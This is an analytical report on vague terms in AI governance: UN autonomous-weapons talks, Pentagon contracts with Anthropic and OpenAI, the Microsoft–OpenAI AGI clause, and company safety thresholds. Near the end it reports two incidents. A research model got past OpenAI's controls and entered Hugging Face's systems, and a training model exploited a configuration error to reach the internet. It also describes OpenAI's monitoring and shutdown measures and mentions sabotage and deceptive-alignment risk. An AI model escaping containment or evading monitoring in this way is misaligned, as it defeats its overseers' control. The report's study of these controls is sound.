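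During the final session, two diplomats told the reporter Olivia Le Poidevin that the United States had formally approached at least six countries for support on the draft. One of the diplomats took this as a sign that the Americans wanted to reach consensus. The United States could have wanted consensus while also lobbying for the version it preferred, because it had little to gain from an agreement that it would then have to disown.

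The Pentagon evidently thinks it can work with the deleted words when it applies them itself, which makes it harder to believe that they were simply too unclear to use. In 2020 it adopted five ethical principles for AI, two of which require systems to be "traceable" and "reliable". The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 applies those principles to autonomous weapons, and the Post noted that the directive contains clauses similar to some that the UN group dropped.

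The United States therefore probably objected less to the safeguards than to an international text that would let others judge whether it had met them. Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch similarly told the Post that Washington prefers voluntary guidelines to binding rules when it wants to protect a technological lead. The UN report is not binding either, but many governments wanted to build a treaty on it, and a word that was in the report in September would have been hard to keep out of the treaty. This does not mean that the United States plans to field unpredictable weapons, since any army has reason to avoid weapons that may hit its own side.

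The evidence that both countries made cuts is fairly strong. Russia's delegate said that Russia wanted to keep the choice for itself. The evidence about the American motive is weaker, but the revised directive may provide more. If the new version drops the same words, the United States will appear to have turned against the safeguards themselves.

Austria objected to leaving the choice to each state, telling the preparatory meeting that a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations" could undermine international law. Suppose two neighbouring states both promise human control. One requires an officer to approve each strike, while the other counts a programmer's work two years earlier as control. Both will say they have kept the promise, and the first may start to doubt that its restraint is worthwhile.

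### Two more years

The report went to the convention's Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 November 2026. At the September preparatory meeting, governments had disagreed widely about what should come next.

| Government | What it asked for in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Austria | A mandate to negotiate and complete a protocol |
| South Africa | A clear negotiating mandate, and no move to another forum |
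| Switzerland | A legally binding instrument, possibly combined with political commitments |
| Panama | Negotiations on a protocol; if there was only to be more discussion, at most five days of meetings |
| France | Preferably negotiations, but it would work towards any mandate that all could accept |
| China | A mutually acceptable mandate, reached by consensus |
| India | More time for deliberation, and a place to compare national practice |
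| United States | Several years, more sessions, expert subgroups and voluntary exchanges of practice |
| Russia | A further mandate for the group as a forum for discussion, with no new restrictions |

The American request alone is not enough to tell whether the United States wanted to help draft a treaty or obstruct one. Subgroups of lawyers and engineers would be useful to anyone drafting a treaty, and the delegation said they would be necessary. But several more years of meetings would also suit a government that wanted no treaty.

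In October, Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the committee responsible for the subject, proposed fifteen days of negotiations in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol by the end of the talks. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that a group of seven countries had wanted a faster schedule, with twenty-five days of talks and a draft in 2027. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a resolution on the subject in the UN General Assembly. The vote shows where most governments stand, but it cannot bind the weapons convention, where the objectors still have a veto.

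The conference overran into the early hours of Saturday 21 November. The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a Reuters report, says that around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon and that the United States, Russia and Israel, among others, opposed them. States pledged to hold further talks and develop new rules within two years, but did not settle whether the rules would be binding. They agreed to "elaborate" the rules because some states would not accept the word "negotiate".

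Reuters singles out Russia's opposition for weakening the outcome, while JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) blames both the United States and Russia for the failure to get a treaty mandate. Russia certainly did more to hold up the proceedings, as its objections to the rules of procedure forced the cancellation of some formal meetings. It had also used procedure in August, when it accepted the expert group's rules only on the understanding that civil society observers would make no accusations against states.

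Supporters of a treaty can point to the two-year period, which matches Schialer's timetable. A diplomat from one of their countries called the outcome "disappointing but could have been much worse". Opponents can point out that they have promised no treaty. The 2023 mandate also left the nature of the instrument open, and it led to three years of talks and a non-binding report. Nicole van Rooijen of the campaign Stop Killer Robots objected to the delay, saying it puts civilians at risk. Some observers and former military officials now want states to prepare a process outside the convention.

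The disputed words could come back in the new talks. Switzerland has said that the elements that states could not agree to keep in September should remain under consideration. The American list of unfinished work included how existing law applies to these weapons and when states should review a modified system, but not predictability. Any of the 128 parties can block the word again, and a government that does so in 2028 will not have to explain itself publicly if the last session is again closed to the public.

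## What happens when these terms are written into contracts?

A government loses little by blocking a word in Geneva, but the parties to a contract have money at stake, and each expects the other to rely on the wording later. In early 2026 the Pentagon cancelled an arrangement worth up to $200 million with the AI company Anthropic after they failed to agree on two exclusions. Microsoft and OpenAI have repeatedly renegotiated the terms that would apply between them if OpenAI builds "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the work people do.

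### "All lawful uses"

The Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. Anthropic's usage policy for the department was looser than the one for ordinary customers and allowed offensive cyber operations, for example. But it always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

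In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his officials to put an "any lawful use" provision into every contract for AI services. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either label it a "supply chain risk", which would shut it out of defence work, or use a 1950 law to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February he announced the label.

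A contract that allows "all lawful uses" sets a limit that lawyers can look up, but that limit can change as the law changes, and the department writes some of the rules that apply to it. *All Lawful Use*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, makes this objection. The department's own lawyers are also the first to decide whether a use is lawful, and much of the use is secret.

Anthropic objected that too much surveillance is lawful. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, gave the example of records of Americans' movements and web browsing, which the government can buy without a warrant. AI can combine these records into a picture of anyone's life. His objection to fully autonomous weapons was narrower. He wrote that they might prove critical to national defence, but that today's models were not reliable enough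 to power them.

### The department's reasons

Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, argued that the government, not individual companies, should have the final say on how the military uses AI, a person familiar with the talks told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). This is a serious argument because Anthropic's managers are unelected, while voters can remove a government and Congress can change the law if it thinks the military has too much freedom.

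Michael also had a practical worry. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* that in early December Michael asked Amodei about a hypothetical case in which hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and Claude could help stop them. Amodei's answer outraged him. Michael later told the court that, at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders had said the department would need to call the company in real time to get an exception. In its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), Anthropic denies that it ever wanted an approval role. If Michael's account is accurate, his objection was a good one, since a missile can cross an ocean in half an hour.

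An exemption for defensive weapons would not have satisfied him. *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (The Next Web, 2026) quotes emails in which he called Anthropic's guardrails "just not workable" and wrote that there was "no distinction in our world" between defensive and offensive weapons. He had a point, because a launcher that shoots down missiles can often shoot down aircraft too.

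In his memorandum of 2 March, which the department used to justify the label, he added that Anthropic had insisted on terms that would "constrain the DoW beyond what is in the law", had become hostile in the press, and had questioned a use of Claude during active operations. He also warned that Anthropic might disable or alter the model during a war.

The government later backed away from much of that last claim. Anthropic cannot access a model once the department has deployed it, or see what users ask. But Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes a version of the argument that doesn't depend on sabotage. He objects to the operational uncertainty that arises when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful uses. An officer unsure whether a planned use counts as "fully autonomous" might hold back, or go ahead and find that the supplier won't provide the next model.

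### Two sets of exclusions

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Department of War on the day Anthropic's deadline expired. It published the main clauses in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) and added to them on 2 March.

| Question | Anthropic's exclusions | OpenAI's published clauses |
|---|---|---|
| Which weapons? | "Fully autonomous weapons", which "take humans out of the loop entirely" | No use to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or department policy "requires human control" |
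| Which surveillance? | "Mass domestic surveillance" | At first, "unconstrained monitoring" of private information; from 2 March, also "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans |
| Does the limit depend on law or policy? | No | Yes |
| How can the company check? | It has no direct view of how the department uses the model | It runs the model in the cloud with its own filters, and has staff with security clearance |

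Anthropic's definition of a fully autonomous weapon uses the word "entirely", which raises the same problem as the British "fully". If a sailor can stop the Phalanx ship's gun, a human is arguably still in the loop, so Anthropic's exclusion may not cover it. In its court papers, the company describes the same exclusion as "lethal autonomous warfare", which could be broader. The "mass" in "mass surveillance" is also vague. Watching a million Americans clearly qualifies, but watching the 5,000 who attended a protest is borderline.

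OpenAI's publicly stated red line, "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems", has no conditions. The clause in its contract, however, bans this use only where some other rule already requires human control. The Pentagon's directive requires "appropriate" human judgement rather than human control. A government lawyer could therefore argue that no rule requires human control of a particular weapon, in which case the ban would not apply to it.

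OpenAI gives another reason for confidence. It supplies its models only through the cloud, and says a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device itself. That is probably right for a small drone that must keep flying when an enemy jams its radio, but it is less convincing for a coastal missile battery with a cable to a data centre.

The wording of 2 March considerably improved the surveillance terms in OpenAI's agreement. The original ban on "unconstrained" monitoring might have allowed any monitoring that had some constraint. The new text covers purchased data, which was Amodei's example, and it omits the word "mass", so it could protect a single person. In both respects it is stricter than Anthropic's phrase.

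But the new text covers only surveillance that is intentional or deliberate. Suppose an analyst asks a model to map a foreign suspect's contacts, and it compiles files on 3,000 Americans along the way. The department could say that it did not set out to watch any of them. Anthropic had raised this risk during the talks, that Claude might end up "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended". The new sentence also begins "Consistent with applicable laws", which can be read as a reminder that the law also applies, or as a limit on the promise. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the next day that nobody had formally signed the new language.

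### Which year's law?

OpenAI says that its contract refers to the relevant laws and policies "as they exist today", so a later change would not loosen the limits. That would address much of the worry about a customer that can rewrite its own rules. One published clause requires testing under the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons and gives a date for the directive, 25 January 2023. But the clause about human control refers to "law, regulation, or Department policy" without a date, and the permission for "all lawful purposes" is also undated. "Applicable law" normally means the law in force when somebody acts.

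Astral Codex Ten reports that OpenAI's head of national security work said the company had intended "lawful" to mean lawful under the law in force at signing. A court might consider that, but it would start with the contract's wording, and the Pentagon may have intended something else. The Pentagon is due to update its directive, so a lawyer advising on a weapon in 2027 may have to decide which version OpenAI's contract refers to.

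### Strict words and strong checks

Anthropic had the stricter clause on weapons but almost no way to know whether the department complied. The court called its usage policy "a purely contractual limit". OpenAI accepted looser wording, but says it can independently verify that the department does not cross its red lines and could terminate the contract after a breach.

Checks help only if the contract's wording makes what they find a breach. Engineers who saw a model directing a weapon would still have to ask whether any law or policy required human control of the weapon. If none did, the use could cross OpenAI's red line without breaching the contract. OpenAI says it keeps full discretion over its filters, so it could still set them to block the request. Its protection may therefore depend more on the filters than on the clause.

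Outsiders cannot tell how strong those checks are. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes more than 400 pages that the outlet obtained by suing the government. The government blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section of an OpenAI document dated 27 February. The pages also included a request for a version of the model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI told The Intercept (2026) that this was an early draft it had rejected, and the department agreed that the request was not in the final contract. The outlet had asked only for final documents, and none of those it received was marked as a draft.

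The department accepted a written limit on surveillance from OpenAI within days of rejecting Anthropic's, so it probably objected less to limits in general than to one that went beyond the law and that a company might enforce. An email from Michael supports this. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received formal notice that it was a risk to national security, he sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." But Michael may have been alone in thinking so, and OpenAI's willingness to sign had by then made Anthropic easier to replace.

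The department wanted the term left open and gave its reason publicly, as the British ministry had in 2024. None of this shows that the department planned mass surveillance, and OpenAI says officials told the company they considered such surveillance illegal.

### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two statutes. On 27 August the district court in San Francisco ruled that one designation was unlawful and that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. The judge added that the department was free to choose another supplier, which Anthropic had never disputed. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1 on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had sufficient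 grounds to see a security risk in continuing to build Claude into its systems.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

The judges in both cases had to interpret "supply chain risk", not "fully autonomous" or "mass surveillance". Congress had defined the term at some length in both statutes. The statute in the San Francisco case refers to the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" a system or otherwise subvert it. The district judge held that Anthropic did not meet that definition, while the appeals court accepted the department's use of the other statute. The rulings don't strictly contradict each other, because the two laws differ, but the definitions clearly left a lot open to dispute.

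### The AGI clause

OpenAI's charter describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI, it received rights only to technology developed before the company reached AGI. TechRadar calls this clause a "rather vague trigger" that only OpenAI could invoke.

Microsoft would lose rights under the contract if OpenAI declared AGI, which gave OpenAI a reason to declare it early and Microsoft a reason to fear that. Suppose the rights were worth $5 billion a year to Microsoft. A declaration four years too soon would cost it $20 billion. The phrase "most economically valuable work" is vague enough that OpenAI's lawyers could have argued for such a declaration.

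In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that Microsoft and OpenAI had privately agreed on a financial test, under which OpenAI would achieve AGI when it had systems that could generate about $100 billion in profits for its early investors. Microsoft needed to know that it would earn a return before it lost its rights, and profit measures that fairly directly. It is an odd measure of intelligence, since a very good advertising system might pass while a machine that cured every disease but was given away free would fail. The test also leaves something open, because somebody has to estimate what a system "could" earn.

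In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Willison, a programmer who has collected the clause's successive versions, quotes the new terms, under which Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. The payments that depended on AGI would continue until verification, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*, and Microsoft accepted limits on computing power if it used OpenAI's technology to build AGI before a declaration.

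The contract thus combined a vague concept, AGI, with a panel to rule on it, a date and a numerical limit. The date matters most for the research rights, which would end after 2030 even if the panel never agreed on what AGI is. Any dispute over those rights could therefore only be about a few years.

On 27 February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI said that their contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it were unchanged, but they did not publish the definition. Two months later they amended the agreement again, and OpenAI (2026) said the new version was "grounded in flexibility, certainty" and a focus on spreading AI's benefits. Foley (2026) explains in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* that it also let OpenAI sell all its services through other cloud companies. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now appear to run until 2030 whether or not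 anyone achieves AGI, which suggests that the companies found it easier to agree on a date than to keep relying on a definition.

### Who pays for a bad definition?

Two contracts are not much evidence, but the difference between them suggests that bargaining power affects the terms. Microsoft would have lost billions of dollars if OpenAI had interpreted "AGI" too broadly, and as OpenAI's main investor and cloud supplier it had the leverage to insist on protection. The Pentagon had less reason to compromise. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns, and at least one of them signed within days.

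A panel of retired judges and officers with security clearance might have met part of the department's objection. It could have reviewed disputed uses afterwards, so no commander would have had to call a company during an attack. But the department would still have given up the final say, which Michael most wanted to keep. Microsoft and OpenAI could each accept a panel because each was giving up power to the panel rather than to its rival.

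The people whom a loose definition would harm most were also absent from the Pentagon talks. If OpenAI had declared AGI too early, Microsoft would have borne the loss and could have sued. But if a model compiles a file on an innocent American, she is harmed more than the department or its supplier. She usually couldn't enforce the contract because she didn't sign it, and she may never learn that the file exists.

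## What do AI companies mean by "frontier" and "dangerous capability" in their own commitments?

Microsoft could have sued OpenAI over the meaning of "AGI" because both had signed the same contract, but nobody else signs when an AI company promises the public that it will be careful with dangerous models. The companies' joint promises in 2023 and 2024 used the word "frontier" to identify the models they covered. The policies each company has since written for itself rely more on descriptions of dangerous capabilities.

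### More powerful than what?

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised, for example, to test models before release and to protect model weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone needs to run a copy. The commitments applied only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", as quoted in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang and colleagues, 2025).

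A rival model that equals the best one falls outside that wording. If the best model in the world scores 100 on some overall measure and a second company builds one that also scores 100, the second company has promised nothing about its model, because it isn't more powerful than the frontier. The promise would apply if the model scored 101, yet at 100 it could help someone make a weapon just as well as the first model could. The word "overall" leaves another gap, since a model could be better than any other at virology and worse at everything else.

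In September eight more companies signed, and the White House changed the comparison to the most advanced model of the company making the promise, probably because of the new signatories. They included IBM, Nvidia and Adobe, which were not competing to build the most powerful general model and so would have had very little to do under the July wording. Under the new wording, a company whose best model scores 80 has to test one that scores 90, but a company that already has a model at 100 does not have to test a cheaper one at 99.

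Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, in July 2023. It defined frontier models as large models that "exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced existing ones, which excludes models that only equal them. The Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the European Union endorsed at a summit in Britain in November 2023, included those models by defining the frontier as models that "match or exceed" the most advanced existing ones. Sixteen companies used the same phrase in the commitments they made at the Seoul summit in May 2024.

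| Text | A model that equals the world's best | A company's own best so far, still behind its rivals | A specialised biology model |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House, July 2023 | No | No | No |
| White House, September 2023 | Yes, if it beats the company's own best | Yes | Probably not |
| Frontier Model Forum, July 2023 | No | No | No |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Yes | No | Possibly |
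| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Yes | No | No |

The July wording helped the companies by not requiring them to test products they were already selling. That is weak evidence that the wording was chosen for that reason, since almost any promise about future models would have the same effect. The quick change in September looks more like drafters correcting a mistake.

"Match or exceed" is still vague, because there is no agreed scale for measuring capability, and the best model at writing software may not be the best at chemistry. The vagueness did little harm in the Bletchley Declaration, which describes where risks arise and places no requirements on particular companies. It matters more in the Seoul commitments, where the definition determines which models a company has to assess.

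### Each company sets its own limit

At Seoul the companies promised to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately reduced. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Each company chooses its own thresholds, though the text suggests that it take advice from its home government. The text also requires that it be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold, but it does not specify a number of deaths, a sum of money or a probability at which risk becomes intolerable.

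This openness probably made the agreement possible. The signatories included Amazon, France's Mistral, South Korea's Naver, an institute in Abu Dhabi and the Chinese company Zhipu. They made different products and operated under different governments. To set a single limit, all sixteen would have had to agree on how much risk is too much. The openness also suited any company that wanted to promise as little as possible.

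The safety frameworks that followed vary a good deal. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, compares those of twelve companies and finds that all twelve cover accountability and how the company updates its policy, while nine cover how often it tests. Only eight contain conditions for halting development. The four without them are from Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI, all of which had signed at Seoul.

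### Biological weapons

Every leading company treats help with biological weapons as a dangerous capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, sets two thresholds for this capability. A model reaches the lower one if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages". It reaches the higher one if it can replace the scarce experts a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon.

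Footnotes make the higher threshold much more specific. The team might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, the experts might number only in the hundreds worldwide, and the weapon would have to be capable of at least as much harm as COVID-19. The comparison is with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023, rather than the current frontier, so a company cannot excuse a model by pointing out that last month's model was already just as helpful.

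The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also uses a fixed year as its baseline. It puts a model in the "High" category if the model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's test, in the September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, was whether a model would help people with low to medium resources enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Google DeepMind (2025) said it had sharpened these definitions to identify the threats that need the strictest treatment. The current edition, version 3.1 (Google DeepMind, 2026), adds "tracked" levels alongside the critical ones.

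None of these phrases is defined by a test score. In a typical test, researchers might ask one group of novices to plan a weapon with the model's help and a second group to do it with only the internet. If the first group gets 40% of the steps right and the second gets 20%, the model has doubled the novices' score. Whether that is "significant" or "meaningful" is a matter of judgement, and so is how well a written plan predicts what the novices could do in a laboratory. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" about which evaluations will settle the question.

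Company executives make that judgement. At Anthropic they are the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, whose duties include "making judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". They inform the board and a separate trust afterwards, and need their approval only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models pose similar risks. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations to the company's leaders, and a board committee oversees them. *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, a summary by ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, reports that an internal body must approve a written safety case before Google DeepMind can deploy a model broadly. The analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the update an improvement but objects that the framework still relies on internal judgement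 "with limited external accountability".

Companies that interpret their own thresholds have a reason to find that their models fall short, but they do not always choose the most convenient answer. In May 2025 Anthropic added the safeguards for its lower biological threshold to Claude Opus 4, saying it had not established that the model had crossed the threshold but could no longer rule it out. OpenAI did much the same two months later with ChatGPT agent. Both companies accepted filters that sometimes block legitimate biologists.

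### AI that speeds up AI research

Companies have had more trouble defining dangerous autonomy. Google DeepMind (2024) listed it as a separate domain in the first version of its framework. Google DeepMind (2025) organised the second version around misuse and deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to share its developers' aims. The current version merges misalignment with the automation of AI research. Companies worry about this automation because a model that improves AI could bring about every other dangerous capability sooner than anyone could prepare for it.

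Anthropic's threshold has two tests, and meeting either is enough. A company's models meet the first if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which the policy defines as a doubling of its pace.

In the policy's example, computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient in a normal year, for a combined 9-fold gain. Two normal years bring a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold, so doubling the rate of progress means an 81-fold gain in one year.

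To cross the threshold, progress has to be twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has sustained over at least three generations of models without that help. If progress without AI would have slowed to 3-fold a year and AI tools bring it back to 9-fold, the tools have doubled the rate, because two years at 3-fold make 9-fold. But the company has not crossed the threshold if it managed 9-fold a year before it had those tools.

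It must also be plausible that automation caused much of the doubling, and likely that the trend will lead to even faster progress.

OpenAI's highest threshold for self-improvement is harder to reach than Anthropic's. Under the April 2025 framework, a model reaches "Critical" if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if, for several months running, it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that took in 2024. A company whose progress tripled in speed could therefore cross Anthropic's line without meeting OpenAI's speed test. In its September 2025 wording, Google DeepMind asked whether AI progress was "substantially accelerating from historical rates" and gave no multiple. The same acceleration might count as a dangerous capability at one company and not at the other two.

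### One threshold, five changes

Anthropic publishes a reason for most of its revisions, so the changes to its threshold for autonomy and AI research are unusually easy to follow.

| Date | What the policy covered | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | A model that could copy itself and adapt on its own would trigger stronger safeguards | It wanted some threshold while it worked out what the threats were |
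| October 2024 | That ability became a "checkpoint" for more testing; a threshold for AI research joined it | The original level did not need the stronger safeguards, and AI research could outpace efforts to assess risk |
| March 2025 | Two research thresholds: automating entry-level research, and dramatically speeding up progress | To clarify which capabilities need more than the existing safeguards |
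| February 2026 | Two years of 2018–2024 progress in a single year | Part of a complete rewrite |
| April 2026 | The doubling refers to AI capabilities, not to researchers' productivity | Readers had noticed that the text allowed both readings |
| July 2026 | AI that only offsets a slowdown does not count | The threshold should capture the start of runaway self-improvement |

The February 2026 change invites the most suspicion. On 10 February Anthropic (2026) said that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold for automating entry-level research. It added that ruling out a crossing was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later it released the rewritten policy, and the current version has no entry-level threshold.

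The two later clarifications also adopt the reading that is harder to meet. Doubling researchers' productivity doesn't necessarily double progress, because researchers also need computing power, so a company would probably double productivity before it doubled progress. A model that offsets a slowdown might have counted before July.

But honest uncertainty explains much of this history. Anthropic volunteered the admission about subjectivity, and responded by publishing a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work, even though the policy did not require one. The present policy covers sabotage under a separate threshold. Anthropic concedes in the changelog that the research threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". This evidence doesn't rule out that the company was also relieved to lose a threshold that its next model might have crossed.

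Anthropic weakened the promise attached to the definition as it made the definition more precise. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. The current policy separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic says of the more ambitious recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if one careful company stops while others carry on, the least careful will set the pace. It still promises to delay in some circumstances, for example if it has a clear lead in building highly capable models and cannot make a strong argument that the risk is contained.

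In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky (2026), who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, acknowledged a move away from "hard commitments" and expected some people to be upset. He pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the policy. Readers who compare only the definitions would miss this change, because a company can define a dangerous capability precisely and still promise very little about how it will respond.

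### A threshold met by expectation

In November 2026 Anthropic announced in a draft prospectus for investors that it had met the threshold for AI research. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared three versions of the prospectus. In the first, from 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might notice a significant acceleration only after it had occurred. On 2 November the company added that this had already happened. On 10 November it said it had met the threshold. It based this judgement on its expectations for future models and its general pace of progress, not on how its current models performed.

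The day before, Anthropic had said in its technical report on a new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. As Zinner points out, both statements can be true, because the earlier one is about a single model and the later one is about the company's progress. The policy allows this by counting a doubling that Anthropic will "observe or expect".

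The difference may affect what Anthropic must do. Its policy requires a full outside review when a risk report has significant redactions and covers a "highly capable" model, defined as one that crosses the research threshold. If the company's forecast has crossed that threshold but no model has, a lawyer could argue that the requirement does not yet apply. Anthropic has not made that argument and had already let METR review its August risk report. In the prospectus, Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications.

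Even a threshold of exactly 2 has borderline cases. In August Anthropic reported an acceleration of less than a factor of 2, but METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had already crossed the threshold by 15 July. Zinner reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version's figures, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed. In the policy's own example, a factor of 1.97 would mean a 76-fold gain in a year instead of 81-fold, a difference too small for anyone to measure.

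The expected acceleration is even harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind or how fast it thought they would make progress, and it withheld some of its forecasts because they might help competitors. Still, Anthropic declared the threshold met when it could have used the uncertainty to wait, which suggests that it did not revise the definition mainly to avoid crossing the threshold.

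### What OpenAI can state in seconds

OpenAI has also declared that one of its models crossed a threshold the company had set. *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, put OpenAI's Astra model in the "Critical" category for cybersecurity, the first model the company had placed there. A model meets this threshold if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. "Many" and "well-protected" are vague, but OpenAI did not use that vagueness to keep Astra below the threshold.

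By then OpenAI was already rewriting the framework that contains the line. In July, a research model had got past OpenAI's controls during a cybersecurity test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had no plans to release that model, so a promise that applied only before a public release would not have covered it. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%.

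OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, sorts its safeguards by whether a model is in research, in use by staff, or released to the public. A model has to pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a detailed Japanese account of the document. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it does not think it can yet depend on a model's alignment to prevent harm. OpenAI therefore does not have to prove that a model is dangerous before containing it.

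Some of the new commitments are precise. OpenAI trains its frontier models without an internet connection, and a central system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. That limit doesn't include the time it takes to detect a problem and give the order. On 20 September, a model in training used a configuration error to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person started checking three minutes later, but stopping the job took about two and a half hours. OpenAI now says that jobs stop automatically when it detects that a model has reached the internet, which should remove most of that delay if the detection works.

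The evidence a model needs to pass a review is harder to quantify than the time a computer takes to stop, and OpenAI has no comparable measure of whether a model is safe enough to continue. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, proposes safety cases, which are structured arguments like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls them an "aspirational north star" and says it is still working on a framework for them.

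### How outsiders have scored the promises

Wang and colleagues turned the eight White House commitments into a detailed scoring rubric and used it to assess whether sixteen signatories had kept them, based on what the companies had disclosed publicly. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, with eleven of the sixteen scoring zero.

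A zero means that a company disclosed nothing the researchers could credit. The company may have had excellent security without disclosing it, perhaps because describing its defences would help thieves. But without disclosure, the public cannot tell whether a company kept this promise or ignored it. A company behind the frontier could also answer that the July wording never covered its models.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria from risk management in safety-critical industries, covering how companies identify, analyse, reduce and govern risks. The frameworks scored between 8% and 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, so the grades were low partly because each framework fell short of practices other companies had already adopted.

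They found that companies generally failed to quantify the risk they would tolerate or specify the capabilities at which they would pause development. METR's count of eight policies with conditions for halting may look more favourable because METR checked only whether a policy contained such conditions, not how specific they were. The grades predate Anthropic's rewrite of its policy and the latest version of Google DeepMind's. The newer Anthropic policy might score better on definitions but worse on commitments to pause.

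### Would an early number have been the wrong number?

Companies reply that precise thresholds would have been set in the wrong place. Anthropic's case is the best documented. Its first policy included tests every three months and a safety margin based on a sixfold increase in computing power. After a year, the company found that the schedule made its teams rush their evaluations and that nobody could predict capabilities well enough to calculate the margin. Anthropic dropped fixed tests in October 2024 because they "may miss emerging risks or be overly conservative", and because its most accurate tests kept changing.

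The early autonomy threshold supports this argument, because Anthropic later concluded that a model could reach it without needing the stronger safeguards. If a law had contained that threshold, companies might have spent years guarding against the wrong thing.

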